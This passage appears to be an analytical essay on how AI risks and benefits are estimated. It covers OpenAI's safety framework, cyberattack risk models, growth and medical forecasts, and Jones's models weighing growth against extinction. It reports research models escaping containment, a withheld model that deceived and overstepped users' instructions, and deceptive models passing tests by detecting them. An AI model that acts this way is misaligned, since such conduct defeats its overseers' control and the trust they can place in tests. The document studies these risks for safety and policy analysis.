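Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Either company could be right about its own models, but outsiders would need comparable test results from both to tell. A pause alone could mean either that a company's models are worse or that the company looked harder for problems.

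OpenAI soon paused again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. Sienicki and Sienicki want researchers to collect measurements of this kind. Detection was much faster than the response here, but one incident cannot establish how often either would work.

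On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

These reasons concern the model's tendencies, which capability thresholds catch poorly because two models with identical skills can differ greatly in how often they lie or exceed their instructions. OpenAI's framework, designed mainly around what a model can do, was therefore not enough for the company's most important release decision of the year. This supports its decision to rewrite the framework.

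The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This would move the main assessment from the end of training to before and during it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

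By November OpenAI had divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* relies mainly on containment in the first stage and more on the model's own alignment in the later ones. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Moving from research to internal deployment is a large step because staff can then let the model work with the company's source code, internal messages and the open internet.

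The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's assessments can stop a product shortly before launch, but weaker evidence that the system as a whole is adequate. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it. A rival with less money or fewer scruples could get the same test results and release the model. OpenAI also decides which failures the public hears about. It published six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. When staff disagree about disclosing an incident, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

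### A risk model for cyberattacks

None of these decisions required an estimate of the probability of harm. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposed methods for making one. In the first, which Murray and colleagues described in 2025, analysts choose a few representative scenarios and estimate how much damage each would cause in a year, with and without AI.

Steve Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cybercrime. They divided each type of attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then considered four ways in which AI could increase the damage: more attackers, more attacks by each attacker, a better chance of success at each step, and more harm from each success. In its simplest form, the calculation is

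expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

The figures below are invented. They describe gangs that lock small firms' files and demand a ransom.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 10% | 25% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
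| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $120 million |

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Without AI, the gang has an 80% chance of getting in, a 25% chance of avoiding detection and a 50% chance of locking the files, which gives a 10% chance overall. In this example, AI makes entry certain and doubles the chance of avoiding detection, which raises the overall chance to 25%. Most of the gain comes from avoiding detection because that step was the bottleneck. A test that measured only how well the model breaks in would have missed this improvement and the increase in the number of attacks.

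Analysts base the figures without AI on historical data where they can. Barrett and colleagues based the figures with AI on models' scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. Neither score can be used directly in the formula, so experts estimated what a given score would mean for each input. The analysts expressed these estimates as ranges and used Monte Carlo simulation to turn them into a range for yearly damage.

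They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, though for different reasons. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, and in others it let them work faster or let less skilled people take part. Knowing the reason helps a defender even if the totals are wrong. For example, an extra security check on new customers might deter beginners but not experts who now work faster.

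The estimates that connect test scores to crime are the weakest part of the procedure. Few people know enough about both cybercrime and AI to make them, and Barrett and colleagues supplemented human experts with language models simulating experts. Jackson and colleagues cite promising results for this method but warn of circularity, since the language models are helping to assess systems of their own kind. A capable enough model could even have a reason to report that models like itself are safe.

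### Estimating the chance of crossing a threshold

The second proposal, from an earlier paper by Jackson and colleagues, starts from the decision a regulator must make. Analysts use a Bayesian network linking the model's capabilities, the attackers, the defences and the possible harm to calculate the probability that harm will exceed a stated limit. A high enough probability would trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

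The two approaches can rank the same dangers differently. Suppose one kind of attack causes $20 million of damage every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion, so that their expected damage is equal. A regulator concerned with California's limit of $1 billion could ignore the first but would have to worry about the second. An insurer setting next year's premiums for thousands of small firms would find it more useful to know about the first.

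Both approaches still require judgement. The scenario method can omit the attack that actually happens, and the network needs many conditional probabilities for which there is little data. The best model for deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may also be a poor guide to which safeguard would help most, which is another reason to use several models. Jackson and colleagues also note that loss of control has no shared catalogue like MITRE ATT&CK yet, so analysts would have to agree on the steps involved before they could estimate any of them.

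### Looking for harms that nobody has listed

Both proposals work best for dangers that analysts already have in mind. Wisakanto and colleagues developed a framework to make the search for dangers more systematic. They called it PRA for AI, after the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. Assessors work through four groups of features: what the system can do, what it knows, what its tools and permissions let it act on, and which parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they consider what harm could follow if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. A medical model that knows a great deal about viruses might help a terrorist, while one that knows too little might misdiagnose patients.

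The assessors then trace each danger forwards from the system to society and backwards from possible harms to their causes. They place each risk in a band, record their assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Bands are less exact than percentages, but they avoid implying a precision the evidence lacks when it can't distinguish 2% from 4%. The method makes ordinary dangers harder to overlook, but it can still miss one that arises from a feature nobody has thought of.

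*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) suggests paying people to imagine worst-case scenarios. Its example is an American terrorism insurance programme that in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the amount of explosive, the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car and the wind direction. No such attack has occurred, but insurers can make a reasonable estimate because they know which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

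Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write equally detailed stories about AI catastrophes and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each one is. The teams would repeat the process so that, over time, people imagine more of the possible catastrophes before they happen.

In the mathematical model behind the proposal, catastrophes occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. Suppose an analyst who looks only at past incidents estimates an expected loss of $30 million a year. The first team then describes a failure of automated banking, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 500 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion. This adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, raising it to $130 million. The estimate rises because the analyst had given zero probability to an event that had never happened, not because the risk itself has grown.

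The process might also reduce exaggerated fears. A vague prospect of disaster can feel likely, but an underwriter who has to price a story with nine necessary steps may conclude that it is very unlikely. Yet vivid details can make people overestimate a risk, which may be why Grace's respondents gave a higher probability when the question named a specific mechanism. Separating the two teams would help only if the underwriters resist that effect. The Atlanta example is easier to price than most AI scenarios, because insurers already know the value of what the bomb would destroy. For a takeover by a superintelligence, they would have to guess both the probability and the loss.

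### How far the results can be trusted

Analysts cannot check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as they can with a flood model, and Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for a record to build up would defeat the purpose of modelling them. Even for cybercrime, reports of losses vary widely, and standard databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI for everything, analysts will also find it harder to identify a comparison group that does not use it.

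Analysts can still check how a risk model responds to its inputs. If a large change in one input barely alters the result, an error in that input matters little. If the same few inputs matter most whichever experts supply the numbers, the model's structure is at least coherent, though the model can still be wrong.

Tests of the AI systems themselves have a different weakness, because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This makes a pass less informative than a failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. An honest model passes the company's test 95% of the time, and a deceptive one that does not notice the test passes 10% of the time. If a deceptive model never notices, a pass lowers the chance of deception to less than 3%. If it notices half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance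 of deception only to about 13%. A failure still raises it to nearly 70%. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than any company would have for trusting a model because it passed the same tests.

Assessments also go out of date. In autumn 2026, METR published a report from inside Anthropic on how AI is accelerating AI research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many forecasters responded by predicting that superintelligence would arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines dramatically. Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

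Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated their forecasts earlier, since METR's report largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Many sceptics remain. METR's report is evidence about the speed of AI progress, and someone could accept all of it and still expect developers to keep control.

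Rapid AI progress is in itself a problem for the companies' procedures. If an assessment takes three months and AI research runs at four times its old pace, the field will make what used to be a year's progress before the assessment is finished. A company can respond by assessing models continuously, as OpenAI now intends to do during training, or by slowing development until the assessment is complete.

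The results of today's assessments will also be hard to extend to superintelligence. The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm, and a developer could not make that argument about a system that outperforms whole fields of experts. That would leave arguments that the system would not try to cause harm or that something would stop it if it did. OpenAI says that current research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from the models it is training. In July and again in September, those models got past the barriers meant to contain them.

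## Estimating the benefits and what they should be compared with

Companies keep training advanced AI models because they expect enormous benefits from them. An estimate of those benefits needs the same care as an estimate of harm, so it should specify the system, the date, the alternative it is being compared with, and the probability. Most estimates leave out at least one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known optimistic account. It describes a world with very capable AI "if everything goes right", so it is a best-case scenario and the counterpart of a worst-case scenario in which humanity goes extinct.

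### Economic growth

AI could raise output by doing existing work more cheaply and by speeding up the research that makes everyone more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electrification and the internet did not change that long-run rate.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to make little difference within ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a short formula:

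productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu estimates that AI will profitably perform only about 5% of tasks in that time. His upper limit for the total productivity gain is 0.66%, which implies an average saving of about 13% on those tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a gain roughly ten times as large. Both estimates first appeared in 2024, when models could do far less, and the formula leaves out any speed-up in research. Acemoglu's figure is reasonable for office tools of that period but has little bearing on superintelligence.

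Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider much more powerful AI and still find limits, which they call weak links. A builder with unlimited free design software still needs electricians. Suppose AI performs tasks that make up a share s of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily.

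| Work that AI does with infinite productivity | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of the economy) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Unlimited thinking at no cost would therefore raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred value of σ, but would more than triple it at the highest value here. The estimated gain depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from past technologies.

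Those gains happen once. Jones and Tonetti also model automation that speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Income can't actually become infinite, so the second result means only that growth becomes extremely fast before the model stops making sense.

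Other models reach that point sooner. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they say the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. They consider these bottlenecks important but argue that automation could still outrun them if it spread fast enough. Physical work is the most obvious obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, human labour will still be needed, even with unlimited computing power.

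In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth of 4–5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. Double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on whatever has been automated. They also suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, because growth rates are easy to misjudge. Growth of 4.7% a year would make it twice as rich, and 16.6% would make it ten times as rich.

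Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were more cautious. Their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, rising to 3.5% in 2050 if AI could outperform people at many tasks and run companies by 2030. They gave that scenario a 14% chance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find a boom in data-centre construction but only small measured effects on productivity so far.

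For the next decade, the evidence favours growth of a few per cent a year over explosive growth. Nobody has a comparably good estimate for superintelligence, because a system that could design and run its own robots might remove the weak links on which the cautious forecasts depend. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

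### Medicine and longer life

Amodei's most detailed forecast is about biology. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and directs experiments through robots and human assistants. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new method such as gene editing. If AI made these discoveries ten times as often, the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He expects this to end most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and to double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

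The lifespan forecast is the weakest of these. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But as he acknowledges, that increase came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Those gains can't be repeated, and reaching 150 would require medicine to slow ageing itself.

Clinical trials are the main obstacle to faster medical progress. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that discovered it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, making the process only 1.5 times as fast. Amodei replies that researchers could test many drugs at once, and that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports his second point, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect's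 size. A drug that works three times as well therefore needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But a smaller trial would still miss rare side effects, and testing a treatment for ageing might take decades.

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. According to the company, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which is about the wait sceptics would predict. Reaching Phase 3 is good evidence that AI can find a promising drug, but not yet that the drug works.

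Health may be the largest benefit. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on growth, and national income statistics would capture much of that gain poorly or not at all.

### Scientific discovery

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for results from patients. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs came with versions a computer can check.

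In most sciences, answers are harder to check. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The formula for weak links gives a rough estimate that, for a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of research, measured by cost, with infinite productivity if σ is 0.5, and 99.5% if σ is 0.3. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many bottlenecks, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. Such workarounds are plausible in some fields and would raise the share of research that AI can do. But the mathematical results are weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up in biology, because they come from the field where bottlenecks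 matter least.

### Protection against other dangers

Toby Ord's estimates can help quantify Yudkowsky's argument that AI might be the best protection against every other existential risk. Ord put the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. A superintelligence might design vaccines within days and spot outbreaks early. But even if it eliminated the pandemic risk, it would reduce existential risk by about 3 percentage points, much less than the 10 that Ord attributes to AI.

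The case is stronger over a longer period, because pandemic risk recurs every century while the first superintelligence arrives only once. A risk of one in thirty per century compounds to about 29% over a thousand years. This figure assumes nothing else would reduce the risk, though better ventilation, stockpiles of protective equipment and narrower AI for vaccine design all might.

It is unclear even whether AI would increase or reduce the danger of war. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will advance peace or democracy as he expects it to advance health, since both sides in a conflict can use it and it makes surveillance and propaganda easier. AI that helps design vaccines may also help someone design a disease. An analyst should count only the net reduction in these dangers as a benefit.

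### Who gains and who may lose

A large total gain could leave many people worse off. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones et al., 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. At that lower share, the economy would have to grow by a third for workers' total income to return to its earlier level (0.60 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 1.33). This would take just over two years at 15% a year, but some workers who lost their jobs might never share in the recovery.

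Owners of capital would do better than workers. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, even though he expects it to do little for growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast for the rapid scenario was for the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. According to Trammell and Korinek, wages might rise or fall if machines could do essentially all work, depending partly on how scarce natural resources became.

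The poorest countries have the most to gain from AI but may wait the longest for its benefits. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He calls 20% annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and does not expect it by default.

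Everybody would share the risk of extinction, including people who received none of these benefits. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström therefore argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Such a vote would be hard to organise, but the objection identifies a flaw in any calculation that adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them.

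### What only superintelligence would add

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% of AI researchers in a 2024 University College London survey said AI has more benefits than risks. The question covered AI in general, so a researcher could hold that view and still oppose superintelligence. Advocates and critics often blur the distinction between the two when they treat a cure for cancer as a reason to build the most powerful system possible.

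A benefit counts in favour of superintelligence only to the extent that narrower or slower AI would not provide it:

extra benefit = benefit with superintelligence − benefit with the best alternative.

Here is an invented example. Superintelligence would bring benefits worth 100 units if it went well, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Narrower AI would bring 60 units with a 1% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe destroys the benefits and causes a further loss. If that loss is 500 units, the expected values are

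superintelligence: 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 500 = 40

narrower AI: 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 500 = 54.4.

| Further loss in a catastrophe | Superintelligence | Narrower AI | No advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70 | 57.4 | 0 |
| 500 | 40 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 49.4 | 0 |

Superintelligence is worth building if the loss is below 900 units when the alternative is no advanced AI, but only if the loss is below 340 when the alternative is narrower AI. An analyst who forgot the narrower option would wrongly recommend building superintelligence for any loss between those figures.

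The result depends as much on the assumption that narrower AI would provide 60% of the benefit as on the risks. If it provided only 20%, its expected value with a loss of 500 would be 14.8, which is lower than superintelligence's. The right percentage probably differs between benefits. Systems well short of superintelligence produced the mathematical proofs and found rentosertib, so narrower AI might provide most of the gains in areas like these. A lifespan of 150 or an economy that doubles every few years may require something much closer to Amodei's millions of geniuses. Existing growth forecasts can't be used to settle the percentage, because Acemoglu and Amodei consider different systems, and the difference between their forecasts mostly reflects their disagreement with each other.

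The scope of a ban matters for the same reason. Barrett and Baum warn that giving up superintelligence could also mean losing the benefits of related narrow AI. In the example, a ban on both would forgo all 100 units, while a ban that allowed narrow AI would forgo 40. Governments might find the narrower ban harder to enforce, since the same chips and research can serve both kinds of AI, and a general agent sold for office work is not narrow and carries some risk.

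### The cost of waiting

Slower development would postpone the benefits of superintelligence, and some people would die before receiving them. Häggström quotes Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom uses this figure in a life-expectancy calculation that often favours building superintelligence early.

A year's delay in developing superintelligence would account for only some of that year's 62 million deaths. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of them, and narrower AI would prevent 60% of that half anyway. The delay would then lead to 62 million × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 12 million deaths, provided that superintelligence would have gone well. An advocate of delay still has to show that the reduction in risk justifies those deaths.

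A postponed benefit may also never arrive. A temporary ban could become permanent, or a war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips. If the 40 units that only superintelligence would add arrived evenly over a century, starting 20 years late would lose 8 of them. If there were also a 10% chance that the delay never ended, the remaining 32 would be worth 28.8 on average, for a total expected loss of 11.2 units. A five-year pause with a firm end date would lose only 2, but it would leave much less time to make the system safe.

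## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

To compare economic gains with the risk of extinction, an analyst needs a common scale for income and lives that shows how much extra income would make up for a 1% chance that everyone dies. The economist Charles Jones uses utility, a measure of how good a life is for the person living it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper that became a journal article in 2024, he asks how long society should keep using an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all.

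### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose society can switch on an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The only choice is how many years, T, to leave it on. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up", and chose growth of 10%, five times the long-run American rate, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. To keep the calculation short, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then stay at the new level forever:

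consumption = today's consumption × e^(0.10 × T)

chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × T)

The model also needs a value for life. US agencies use about $10 million as the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, this comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 Jones uses for an average American's yearly consumption.

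Now consider running the AI for one more year. Each future year is worth six times what a person consumes in it, so an extra 1% chance of losing it costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. The extra growth is worth 10%, so the AI should stay on. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the cost rises. Society should stop when

yearly risk × value of a year of life = yearly growth.

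With these figures, it should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year brings a 12% loss and only a 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on. It should also refuse a 1% risk if growth is only 5%, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline range. Analysts should be wary of combining a very high growth forecast with a very low risk, because the same abilities could produce both the growth and the danger. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones as saying, "Maybe those two things go together."

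### Why the answer swings so widely

The time it takes for the value of a year of life to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Jones uses a standard family of utility curves in which a number called γ (gamma) sets the speed. Write c for consumption as a multiple of today's, and count death as zero. Then:

- **γ = 1 (logarithmic utility):** utility is 6 + ln c, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times yearly consumption.
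- **γ = 2 (more risk-averse):** utility is 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times yearly consumption.

In the logarithmic case, 6 + ln c reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so people should become about 55 times richer before they stop. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. In the other case, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c = 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%.

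| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

On the logarithmic scale, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so a large enough fortune can always justify a gamble. A two-thirds chance of being 55 times richer, with death as the alternative, is worth 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, which is more than the 6 people have if they don't gamble. On the other scale, people already live comfortably, at 6 out of a possible 7. The same gamble is worth only 0.67 × 6.98, or 4.7, because extra money can add at most 1 to the 6 they would risk losing.

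Jones finds the logarithmic results (γ = 1) unappealing when growth becomes extreme, because they imply that unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts γ measured from people's behaviour at around 1.5. That would mean running the AI for about eight years, with a total risk of about 8%.

The more cautious curve also has a weakness, because its ceiling of 7 reflects what money can buy today, and AI might create products that don't exist yet. A medieval king, for example, could not have bought antibiotics at any price. If new products raise the ceiling, people have more to gain than the curve implies.

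### What longer lives add

Jones's second model includes the possibility that an AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Society now makes a single choice between using AI permanently and never using it, and any extinction happens at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting.

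| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a risk-averse society, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited wealth. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they can be compared directly with the years lost to extinction. Jones discounts later years at an effective rate of 1% a year. With a 1% chance of dying each year, a person's future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as a certain 50, so people could accept a 25% risk of extinction even if they became no richer. Economic growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points of acceptable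 risk.

In the model, people who care more about the distant future accept less risk, provided AI does not lengthen lives. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

The second result depends on how the model treats population. Births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster. Jones adds up the utility of everyone who ever lives, so with little discounting, the future population dominates the sum. A reader who doubts that creating more people can compensate for a 91% chance of killing everyone now alive should reject the result, even if the rest of the model seems reasonable.

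harsimony tested how much this matters by assuming that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 52% when every extra person counted equally. It fell to 36% when utility rose with the logarithm of population, and to 8% with a more cautious curve. The 36% is probably too high, because harsimony set the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero. With today's population, further growth would add relatively little.

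### Growth without AI, and pauses

In Jones's first model, growth stops when society switches the AI off, which exaggerates what society loses by stopping. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets consumption grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%. In another case, the best choice changes to never using AI.

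Houlden also considers a pause before society switches the AI on. In one scenario, the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting, so a 5-year pause lowers it from 1% to about 0.6% and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. Waiting also postpones the growth. Houlden at first found that a pause was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either utility was close to logarithmic or the future counted heavily. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that searched for the best pause length, and the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. In both the original and corrected results, the benefit comes from safety research during the pause, so a pause without such research might gain nothing.

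Faster growth could conceivably reduce the total risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy faces more risk each year until its people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. In this model, faster growth raises the risk in each dangerous year but shortens the dangerous period. The argument is weaker for AI than for growth in general, because the growth would come from the dangerous technology itself, and a superintelligence might arrive before society is rich enough to pay for controlling it.

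### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The basic sum takes one line:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

At the usual dollar value placed on a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth more than a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5 to 10% of output a year. Spending that much is justified only if it would remove the whole risk.

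Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those infected, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity. This shows that a society will accept a large economic loss to avoid deaths, though Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount. Covid was also visible and immediate, and people who stayed at home were partly protecting themselves, whereas someone who pays a tax for AI safety gets no such private protection.

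The full model adds the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% at the end of a decade, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would halve the removable part. If n is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ.

Jones calculates that spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years is optimal and lowers the risk to 0.67%. The optimal amount changes considerably when one assumption changes.

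| Changed assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, with starting risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mainly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Raising the upper limit for the starting risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% is not the probability that large spending is justified.

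Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls about a third of that, $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

### A problem with the baseline

The baseline in Jones's March 2025 draft is inconsistent with a simple cost-benefit calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person (0.158 × 10 × $85,000). It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model appears to mix its units, measuring income and safety spending in decades of output but the value of life in single years of consumption, which would overstate the value of a life tenfold.

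With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It becomes positive once the starting risk passes about 2.4%, and reaches about 8% of GDP a year at a starting risk of 5%. Using consistent units would also make optimal spending zero in many more of the simulation's runs. The published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of its scenarios, but the draft's calculations do not support that conclusion for risks of around 1%.

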